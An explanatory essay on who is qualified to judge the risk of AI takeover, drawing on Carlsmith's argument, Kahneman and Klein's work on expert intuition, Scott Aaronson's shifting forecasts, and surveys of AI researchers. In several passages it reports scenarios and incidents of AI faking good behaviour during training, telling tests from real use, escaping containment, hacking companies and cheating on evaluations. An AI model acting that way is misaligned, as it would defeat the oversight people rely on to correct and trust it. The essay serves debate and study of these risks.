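# Who can judge whether AI could take over: theoretical computer scientists, physicists and the weight of expert opinion

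## What the debate over AI takeover asks, and of whom

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who devised the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, defines it more simply as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (November 2026) included that definition. It also reported a warning from Christiano, which Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer with a Nobel Prize in physics, planned to pass on to government leaders.

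The loss of control has to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they will never again have a realistic means of recovering it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover of decisions qualifies. People could meet both conditions and still be numerous and rich. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three forms the loss can take, drawn from a 2024 paper by Bales: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key part in deciding the future (disenfranchisement). A takeover can also happen without a sudden revolt. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI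 could gradually remove that dependence as it replaces people.

In the takeover scenario that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes, AI systems come to outsmart people, and many of them pursue goals, some of which conflict with human interests. Such a system may prefer a world that it controls, and it may fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of this danger, said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual field) would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk is overblown and fears centralised control of AI more.

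Experts themselves disagree about whether AI could take over. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a digest of it for security professionals, notes that some experts consider a loss of control implausible while others consider it likely enough to matter. Anyone relying on expert opinion therefore has to ask which experts to rely on, and on which questions.

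### Five questions in one

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for concern into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works;
2. people have strong incentives to build and deploy them;
3. systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive enough to deploy;
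4. some deployed systems do seek power, at a cost of, say, more than a trillion dollars;
5. this grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity;
6. that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The premises suit a philosopher who wants to test an argument. They suit someone looking for the right specialist less well, because the opening premise alone combines a claim about what is possible with claims about cost and date. Sorted by the evidence they call for, the technical parts of the debate come to five questions:

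- Can machines exceed human ability at all?
- Can people predict the behaviour of such machines and keep it safe?
- Could such a system gain power in practice?
- When could it exist?
- How likely is the bad outcome?

Two of Carlsmith's premises fall largely outside this list. The premise about incentives is a question for economists and political scientists, and whether disempowerment is a catastrophe is a moral question.

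**Can machines exceed human ability?** A working machine could show that they can, and a theorem or a law of physics could rule it out. Theoretical computer scientists, who supply the theorems, study what a machine can compute and how much time, memory and data it needs. Suppose a program sorts a list of *n* names by comparing two at a time. The names could be in any of *n*! orders (*n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. The program therefore needs 2^*k* ≥ *n*!, or *k* ≥ log₂(*n*!). For 1,000 names, that means at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and neither a cleverer program of this type nor a faster chip can lower that number. Easy lists take fewer. For example, 999 comparisons are enough to confirm that a list is already in order.

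Physicists can work out what the laws of physics allow a computer of a given size and power supply to do. Carlsmith thinks human ability is not the upper limit, partly for physical reasons. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about ten million times faster. This comparison doesn't show how to build a thinking machine. If anyone builds one, it will probably be machine-learning researchers, who design systems that learn from data, train them on large computers and test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

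An in-principle barrier is a law of physics or a mathematical theorem that rules something out however much time, money or skill people spend on it. The uncontested example is the perpetual-motion machine, an engine that does useful work forever without fuel. After each full cycle the engine is back in its starting state, so it holds as much energy as before. Energy cannot be created, so the work the engine gives out in a cycle must equal the energy it takes in, which is zero. A physicist can therefore reject the design without looking at the gears. A barrier this strong against machines that outdo people would end the debate about takeover by such machines. If no such barrier is known, the other four questions remain open.

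**Can people predict their behaviour and keep it safe?** Proof and measurement both have a place here. A theorist may ask whether any procedure could check every possible program for bad behaviour, while AI safety researchers mostly work on particular systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sorts that work into four areas: assessing how severe and how likely a harm is, developing systems that behave as intended, controlling systems already in use by monitoring them and stepping in, and preparing society for the failures that get through. The 2026 edition raised the fourth area to the same rank as the others. Even a good proof has limits in this work. It can show that a system meets its specification, which engineers call verification, but whether the specification was what anyone needed is a separate question,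 which they call validation.

Tests of AI can mislead because some recent models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Bengio and colleagues report in the International AI Safety Report that this ability has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Such awareness used to be a step in a philosophical argument, but laboratories can now look for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can investigate, lists among the preconditions of the danger that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

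**Could such a system gain power in practice?** The answer depends on the world as much as on the machine. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight, and points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that a loss of control may require: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Engineers can test each of these under supervision, and accidents also provide evidence. TVW mentions reports that models broke out of containment during tests and hacked into real companies. These reports bear directly on evading oversight, but much less on whether a system could hold on to power for years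 against people who had noticed.

Much of the relevant knowledge lies outside AI research. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* quotes several specialists, each on a different danger. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, spoke about using AI models to operate nuclear systems. The biologist Steph Guerra of RAND spoke about the design of pathogens, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor about the head start that attackers may gain over defenders in computer security. Khlaaf also complained that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Someone who knows how a power station fails, or how long a laboratory needs to grow a virus, may judge one step in a takeover scenario better than the people who trained the model.

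**When could it exist?** A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Unlike the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion, it can change, because it depends on how much investors spend, how many chips factories make, which ideas researchers happen to find and what governments permit. A government that stopped the building of data centres would change the date but not what physics allows. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030: progress slows or levels off for lack of data or energy, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Measured trends help in choosing between them, but somebody still has to judge whether the trends will continue. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases his view of whom to trust on this difference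 between whether such AI is possible and when it could arrive.

In one poll, researchers agreed much more about whether artificial general intelligence is possible than about when it would arrive. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them online in October 2026, defining such intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only 3.9 per cent thought it impossible, while 22.3 per cent believed that it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five. The sample is small, and agreement that something is possible does not prove that it is. Because the respondents disagreed even about whether such a system already exists, they were disagreeing partly about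 what would count as one.

Forecasters make such judgements professionally or as a serious hobby. They assign a probability to an event with a clear deadline, then score the forecast against what happened. About seven in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability should occur. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, usually on short-range political and economic questions.

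**How likely is the bad outcome?** The answer depends on the answers to all the other questions, and people usually give it as a personal probability. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip, provided that the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. Hinton, in December 2024, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. These numbers are not directly comparable, because takeover, loss of control and extinction are different events, the deadlines run from three years to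 thirty, and Christiano's coin flip applies only if nobody intervenes.

Carlsmith's figure at least has visible parts. With premises that each assume the earlier ones, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

where the bar means "given that". He arrived at roughly 5 per cent by 2070, and a year later raised it to more than 10. Such products are touchy. A person who gives every premise 80 per cent ends up at 26 per cent, and one who gives every premise 60 ends up below 5, though in conversation the two might sound nearly alike. Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and cautions readers about the subjective inputs, the loosely worded claims and the long chain of steps.

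### What makes someone an expert

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In that position, people fall back on expert judgement.

"Expert" can mean someone who knows what others in a field have proved, measured and tried, or someone whose judgement has been trained by experience. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler distinguish intelligence, which is reasoning ability, from expertise, which comes from experience and training and leads to superior performance that the expert can reproduce. On this account, a brilliant physicist who starts studying AI still has to acquire expertise in it.

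*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions under which a trained judgement deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire company commanders whose intuition worked remarkably well.

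Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict the price of a share, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. They also cite long-term political forecasting as an environment with practically no validity, where experienced specialists did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

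An AI takeover would happen at most once, so nobody can have learned its warning signs from repeated cases with quick feedback on their guesses. The regularity that reliable intuition requires is also doubtful, since the systems in question do not yet exist and may differ from those that researchers know. By both conditions, then, a person's eminence adds little reason to trust their gut feeling about the probability of takeover. Their confidence does not help either, since Kahneman and Klein found it an unreliable sign of accuracy.

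Their conditions concern only intuition, however. A theorem about sorting doesn't depend on how good its author's instincts are, because other mathematicians can check each line of the proof. Another laboratory can likewise repeat a measurement, though this is a less perfect check. An outsider therefore needs to trust a specialist less when the specialist offers an argument that others can check than when they offer only a number. If two specialists offer rival numbers, the outsider will need further tests, such as each person's record.

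Dividing the question into smaller ones also makes feedback available on some of them. A machine-learning researcher soon sees whether a training run has worked, and a security tester soon sees whether the model escaped its enclosure. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in one's field but not others, and they regard it as the norm. The research they review lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions with genuine skill, intelligence analysts among those without it, and nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups. An auditor may be excellent at assessing unpaid invoices but poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, a researcher may predict very well how the next model will score on a benchmark but have no special skill in predicting how governments will respond to it. Kahneman and Klein add that both professionals and the people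 listening to them have trouble telling where such expertise ends.

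## The view that theorists can judge what is possible but nobody can judge when

Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. For many years he was willing, as a theorist, to say whether any known law rules out machines cleverer than people, but he saw no sound way for himself or anyone else to say when such machines would arrive.

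There is a good argument for separating the question of whether such machines are possible from the question of when they will arrive. A theorist can check a claim that some law or theorem rules them out, but nobody can check in the same way a date that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. To estimate how far off a missing idea is, a forecaster would need to know roughly what the idea is, and by then much of the work would be done. Still, the theorist can conclude only that no known law forbids such machines, which doesn't show that people can build them.

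### The essay of 2008 and its critics

Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) responds to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology to let people upload their brains to computers and escape death by about 2045, a turning point known as the Singularity. Kurzweil had plotted transistor density, the cost of DNA sequencing and much else on logarithmic scales, and he expected the exponential trends to continue until they reached physical limits. Aaronson agreed that the outcome was "compatible with all known laws of physics" and thought it might even happen if humanity lasted long enough, but he was not convinced that it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300. The one thing he doubted was possible was a machine beyond all human comprehension, because sufficiently powerful computers can all simulate one another.

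Aaronson doubted the date mainly because of his own field, complexity theory, where researchers get used to problems that they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He explained that he did not spend his life on it because nobody could yet answer much easier questions that had to come first. He took the same attitude to human-level AI, and had learned to hedge when people pressed him for an estimate of the time needed. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he thought even the greatest of their predecessors could say nothing very useful about how far away the proof was.

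He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way an unforeseen reason why it was the wrong goal. So the further ahead he looked, the less weight he gave to the lack of a known objection to uploading brains. He applied the same reasoning to his own subject, and never took it for granted that anyone could build a quantum computer.

After explaining why nobody could estimate the distance to human-level AI, he offered a guess of his own. If someone forced him "at gunpoint to guess", he wrote, it looked like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia", with potential for surprises along the way. He based this not on complexity theory but on his limited experience of AI research, which included programming robot footballers at Cornell and some early work on machine learning at Berkeley.

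Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning that AI could be catastrophic, criticized this weak point in a comment below the essay. He agreed that research breakthroughs are very hard to time and that trends in chip performance would not help. But he wrote that being bad at predicting when AI will arrive is not the same as knowing that it is far off. He argued that AI feels very hard to anyone who does not know how to build it, and that people easily mistake this feeling for evidence about when it will arrive. People know enough about what it takes to build a star from hydrogen to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood intelligence that well. According to Yudkowsky, flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

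Bayes' rule makes his point exact. Let *L* be the observation that AI looks very far off, and compare the possibilities that it is 5 years or 100 years away:

P(5 | *L*) / P(100 | *L*) = [P(*L* | 5) / P(*L* | 100)] × [P(5) / P(100)]

If AI would look equally distant in both cases, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the observation doesn't change the odds. The same calculation doesn't support the claim that AI is close either, and Yudkowsky conceded that there might be as much time as Aaronson thought. Yudkowsky's historical examples are also selective, because people achieved both flight and atomic energy. A fair test would include goals that looked fifty years away and did take that long.

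Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected to the guess itself. He could think of a few goals people had reached through centuries of steady progress, but essentially none that had taken millennia.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that there was little worth saying about the subject. In Overcoming Bias' *Aaronson on Singularity*, he agreed that AI written by hand was very hard and far off, but he thought machine intelligence was likely within half a century or so through whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy a particular brain closely enough to run it on a computer. He considered this more deserving of attention than global warming. He wrote that people were ignorant about such things but that study could reduce the ignorance substantially, and that almost no good academics tried because most of them found the subject too silly. If embarrassment keeps able people out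 of a field, a shortage of good forecasts is weak evidence that good forecasts are impossible. Hanson's own forecast does not settle the matter, since it has three decades left to run. So far progress has come from neural networks that learn from data, which fit neither his description of hand-written AI nor brain emulation.

### Uncertainty in the exponent

In 2009 Aaronson and Yudkowsky debated the Singularity on video. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson recalled saying that he knew of no principle to rule out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and, for all he knew, it would take thousands of years. When Yudkowsky expressed incredulity, Aaronson insisted on the point.

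Being uncertain in the exponent means not knowing how many digits the answer has. Suppose the wait will be 10^*x* years, with *x* equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4, so the wait is between 10 and 10,000 years. The median wait is then about 316 years and the average more than 1,400. Someone who believed this could honestly say that AI was centuries or millennia away. But the same belief implies a 10 per cent chance that AI arrives within 20 years, because (log₁₀ 20 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.1, and a one-in-three chance that it arrives within a century. Aaronson gave no such range, and a different one would change the numbers. Still, anyone this uncertain has a reason to prepare for an early date as well as a late one.

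In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the post that announced the video, Aaronson answered readers who found Yudkowsky pushy. He wrote that Yudkowsky's certainty sometimes bothered him too, but that he refused to dismiss an argument just because its author sounded like a know-it-all. He granted that obsession with the Singularity would be sensible for someone who believed it was near and that people could predictably affect its course. He answered "Write your comment" when a reader asked what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do within 20 years.

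By 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI. The invitation had puzzled him, since other people knew so much more about AI. He still saw no reason to think that the human brain is as intelligent as physics allows. He said that mundane things like its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had held the brain back.

He said he had no skill at predicting dates. He had worked in quantum computing theory for 25 years and still could not predict very well what people would discover there within a few years, so he had even less hope of predicting what AI would do to civilisation over a century. If he were good at such predictions, he said, he would be an investor and a multibillionaire. But he allowed that a few people can probably predict correctly decades ahead, so he did not quite hold that nobody can judge when, and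 he did not ask for theorists to decide the whole debate.

In the same interview he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments to make progress, because researchers must have "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". Quantum computing progressed for decades with a theory but few experiments at an interesting scale. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced with plenty of data but almost no theory to explain its successes. Research on keeping advanced AI safe had long had neither, and Aaronson compared it with string theory, which physicists pursue without direct experiments or a clear definition of the whole theory. Filan pointed out that parts of string theory do have exact mathematics. Aaronson thought that working on such parts separately was the right approach, and that systems like GPT had finally made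 this possible in AI safety, since researchers could now try a safeguard and see whether it failed.

Long-range forecasts of when AI will arrive do badly on both Aaronson's test and Kahneman and Klein's requirement of quick feedback. A forecast of AI in 2045 may go uncorrected until that year.

He was more willing to predict the order of events. He expected AI systems to attempt deception and do it badly before any did it well, and he found it implausible that an AI would never try until it was ready to take over the world. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem sounded impossible if abilities instead jumped suddenly. Every clumsy attempt that people catch will seem to confirm that abilities are improving gradually, but people cannot count the attempts they miss.

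Aaronson argued quite differently about what such machines would want. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he questioned the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a brilliant machine devoted to making paperclips was possible, but thought it would take some effort to produce, because education has on the whole improved people's goals along with their abilities. He cited the Second World War, which he thought the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. He expected Yudkowsky to reply with many ways in which AI differs from people. Aaronson's argument draws on history and moral philosophy, so skill in complexity theory does not help anyone assess it.

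### What he took back

Aaronson wrote his December 2023 post after critics on Twitter revived the 2009 video. He wrote that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the prospect that AI might begin to transform civilisation within the next decade. He did not withdraw his claim that in 2009 no trend allowed anyone to predict a date reliably.

Aaronson argued in his defense that Yudkowsky had apparently expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas the advances came from making neural networks larger. Neither of them, nor most AI experts, had foreseen how well that would work. Kurzweil had, but he also made predictions so absurdly precise that Aaronson could not believe in his method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. When he saw evidence during the pandemic that a revolution was coming, he changed his mind,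 while others ridiculed him for taking GPT-3 seriously. He later went to work at OpenAI.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, described a related conflict in the comments. Kurzweil's reasoning seemed to him to be little more than extending curves. But many of Kurzweil's predictions had proved accurate, certainly more so than Norvig's own, so over time Norvig had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side, though he still doubted the method.

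Aaronson did admit that he had misplaced the burden of proof, by asking for evidence from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who predicted none. He had treated not knowing as a reason to expect things to stay much as they were, and he thought most of the world had made the same mistake with COVID in early 2020. Someone with the spread of dates described above also makes this mistake if they plan only for the median date.

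The 2008 argument also made AI look more dependent on theory than it was, because it compared AI to P versus NP. Aaronson had assumed that people would need to answer the easier questions first, but engineers got past those questions without answering them. In 2023 he observed that researchers still did not understand deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would emerge at which size. Engineers could still enlarge a system, run it and see what it did, while someone who needs to understand a proof of P versus NP has no closely similar option.

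Theory had also misled people about what was possible. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented that in 2010 he and his colleagues believed they understood learning reasonably well. Their theory suggested that such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". He concluded that they had vastly overestimated their grasp of the foundations and the complexity of human intelligence. This counts against the view that theorists can judge what is possible. However, Belkin describes an expectation that specialists formed from a theory, not a false theorem, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the two apart. A theorist who says something cannot happen should therefore be able to produce the proof.

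Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that someone could by then build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts were not already trying this, and supposed that they had a good reason he did not know. Deferring to the experts made his forecast worse in this case.

### His statements of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 GPT-5 helped with a proof in Aaronson's own speciality. *The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) explains that the model suggested a function that he and his co-author should have thought of, and would have if they had known more or searched longer. He still considered it a very big deal that an AI could fill such a gap. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson comparing the exchange, with its wrong answers and corrections, to working with a graduate student. Aaronson thought at the time that the model almost certainly could not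 write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

Eight months later an OpenAI model settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, with an exponent that approaches 1 as *n* increases. The model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1, by about 10⁻³⁸, and a human mathematician soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, cautioned that people heard less about the hundreds of problems the model failed to solve. But he challenged doubters who did not accept something like the physicist Roger Penrose's theory that the brain exploits unknown physics to say what ceiling they expected and why.

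Aaronson also told them to compare AI with its state four years earlier and at least draw a straight line through the data, though in 2008 he had criticised Kurzweil for extending curves. The two positions can be reconciled. Kurzweil mostly plotted things that might contribute to AI, such as transistor density, and nobody knew how much of them human-level AI required. By 2026 Aaronson could watch AI's ability itself improve in a subject where he could judge the answers. Extending that record a short way requires fewer assumptions than predicting human-level AI from transistor density.

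In September, Aaronson (2026) went much further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He wrote that twenty years earlier, sceptics in his field would have named the signs that would make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both, he wrote, had now happened. He described his position as the conservative, sceptical one of 2006, updated for the news. He conceded that he had been wrong and Yudkowsky right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes.

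He was applying to himself the kind of test he had set for sciences in the AXRP interview, with the news as the external check. The two signs are not equally strong. The mathematical sign was an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least under a smooth external force. OpenAI apparently had the proof checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The case with no force remains open, and mathematicians disputed who deserved the credit. Even so, the result is strong evidence of ability in a field where people can check answers.

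The sceptics' other sign included agents fanatically pursuing strange goals. In an August post, Aaronson noted that the agents that escaped their test environments were "merely" cheating on evaluations, and that no one had been killed. He regarded the incident as a serious warning, but it fits the sign's description of an escape better than its description of a motive. In September he also wrote that enormous uncertainty remained about what the rest of people's lives would look like. He had changed his mind about the timing, and he did not claim that his training showed how things would end.

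By then Aaronson was making some short-range forecasts himself. In August he called 2026 pretty clearly the last year of mathematics and theoretical computer science research in the familiar style, but doubted that it was anyone's last year alive. The forecast about research concerns the work he knows best, where open problems were being solved daily. He had no such feedback when he wrote about millennia in 2008. His 2009 joke was out of date too, since in June 2026 he suspected that AI had written some of the comments on his blog. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a further wave of proofs in *AI #196*, including, he said, one of the Riemann hypothesis. He summed up Aaronson's response as one expletive repeated four times.

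Christiano, who has long taken the danger of a takeover seriously, worked on quantum computing theory with Aaronson before moving to AI safety about a decade ago. Their shared background in theory can hardly explain why Christiano made that move so much earlier than Aaronson did.

### What physicists have drawn on

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in a newspaper article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than it does in a human brain. Aaronson makes the same point, and physicists are well placed to make it. They also suggested that AI that surpassed the brain could outsmart financial markets and manipulate human leaders. That claim rests on general reasoning, which a reader without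 a physics degree can assess about as well as a physicist can.

Physicists who accept that point still disagree about the rest. Mark Srednicki, a theoretical physicist, commented on Aaronson's retraction in December 2023 that the 2009 position was still correct. He had seen no sign that superhuman AI was anywhere close, and noted that ChatGPT had not even learned to multiply. As a test, he proposed that an AI find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, given only the elementary facts that the proof needs. AI systems have since proved results that no person had managed to prove. Srednicki's test is hard to run fairly because the proof is probably in the model's training data.

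In October 2026, Planet Musings (2026) carried a post by the particle physicist Matt Strassler, who wants a ban on developing and using artificial general intelligence. He considers it a path to "slavery and death for a large fraction of humans", because such machines could learn to do everything people do, but faster, better and without tiring. He is somewhat less worried about specialised machines, even those that surpass every human physicist, unless they can also command a robot army or shut down a banking system. He warned readers that much of the post was half-baked opinion, and his argument does not depend on particle physics. He and Srednicki were writing almost three years apart, and the news in between probably explains some of the difference between their views.

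Strassler does use his professional knowledge on a narrower point. He wrote that AI might invent seven new theories of quantum gravity, but that thinking alone cannot reveal which of them describes this universe. Someone has to test the predictions, and replacing experimental physicists would take great advances in robotics. An AI that tried to take over would face the same limit. If its plan depended on facts nobody had measured, it would have to run experiments or get people to run them, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is.

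## The view that AI researchers are the relevant experts

Aaronson and Strassler formed most of their views of AI outside the companies that build it. Many people on both sides of the takeover debate treat machine-learning researchers as the relevant experts, because these researchers design and train AI systems and see them fail.

AI researchers have the clearest advantage in judging what current systems can do and what still limits them. AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so their staff see the results first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that AI could take over much of the research in these companies unseen by outsiders. Staff can also tell which obstacles have been overcome, at least partly. For instance, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even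 the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got round this by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results after a computer checks them. Staff also see where systems fail. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 could not complete some debugging tasks from the company's own research that take experienced people hours or days.

The advantage shrinks as the question moves away from the machine, since developers get quick feedback on training runs but none on takeovers.

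### Reassurance and alarm from the same profession

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, reviewed the worry that people might lose control of intelligent computers. According to its conclusion, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the members were sceptical that computers would one day design ever more intelligent computers and that there would be a large-scale loss of control.

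Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel put similar questions to individual researchers, asking when AI would match people at science and engineering, how fast it might then improve itself, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. He told them by email that he was not a journalist and was conducting informal interviews for the community blog LessWrong (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered, most of them AI researchers.

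Many AI researchers were unworried. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, the computer scientist Peter Bentley thought it more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world", and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. David Plaisted said the problems of AI seemed too difficult for him to worry yet. Hector Levesque called the risk of extinction low compared with other dangers. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, offered two more of the interviews to the public as reassurance.

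Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, thought there was a 50 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90 per cent chance that it would then reach vastly superhuman intelligence within five years. Yet he put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. LessWrong readers found this combination odd. One of them suggested that Nilsson might not expect intelligence alone to make an AI very powerful. If so, his low estimate depended on a judgement about what makes an AI powerful, which his work on planning and robotics had not especially trained him to make.

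Another reader blamed the low estimates on ignorance, complaining that none of the researchers except Nilsson seemed to know the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI would develop drives such as self-preservation. But Nilsson, who had recommended one of Omohundro's articles to Kruel, still answered 0.01 per cent. Other readers blamed the questions, which they found loaded and vague about what "human-level intelligence" meant.

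Kruel also interviewed Shane Legg, an AI developer who was worried about the risks. According to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, the interview took place in 2011, a year after Legg and others founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century and that human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028. He put the chance that it would cause human extinction within about a year of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

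By 2015, people who took the danger seriously were appealing to researchers' authority too. The blogger Scott Alexander collected the opinions of eminent AI researchers, and Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) recommended his list to readers who had mostly heard from public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Alexander included only full professors at good universities who had highly cited papers, and respected scientists at large companies. People can meet these criteria by being good at AI research, without being able to judge what AI will do to the world.

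The best-known appeal of this kind came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it. *Experts are highly concerned*, an introduction for general readers, stresses that the founders of all the main frontier AI companies also signed. Their signatures show that people who knew a lot about AI shared the worry. But the statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it.

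Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology can hardly explain his disagreement with them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, with Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent. Someone who trusts the inventors still has to choose between them, and a majority of two out of three people is weak evidence.

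### The intelligence-explosion paper of 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, but also a philosopher, Hilary Greaves, and an economist, Anton Korinek. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

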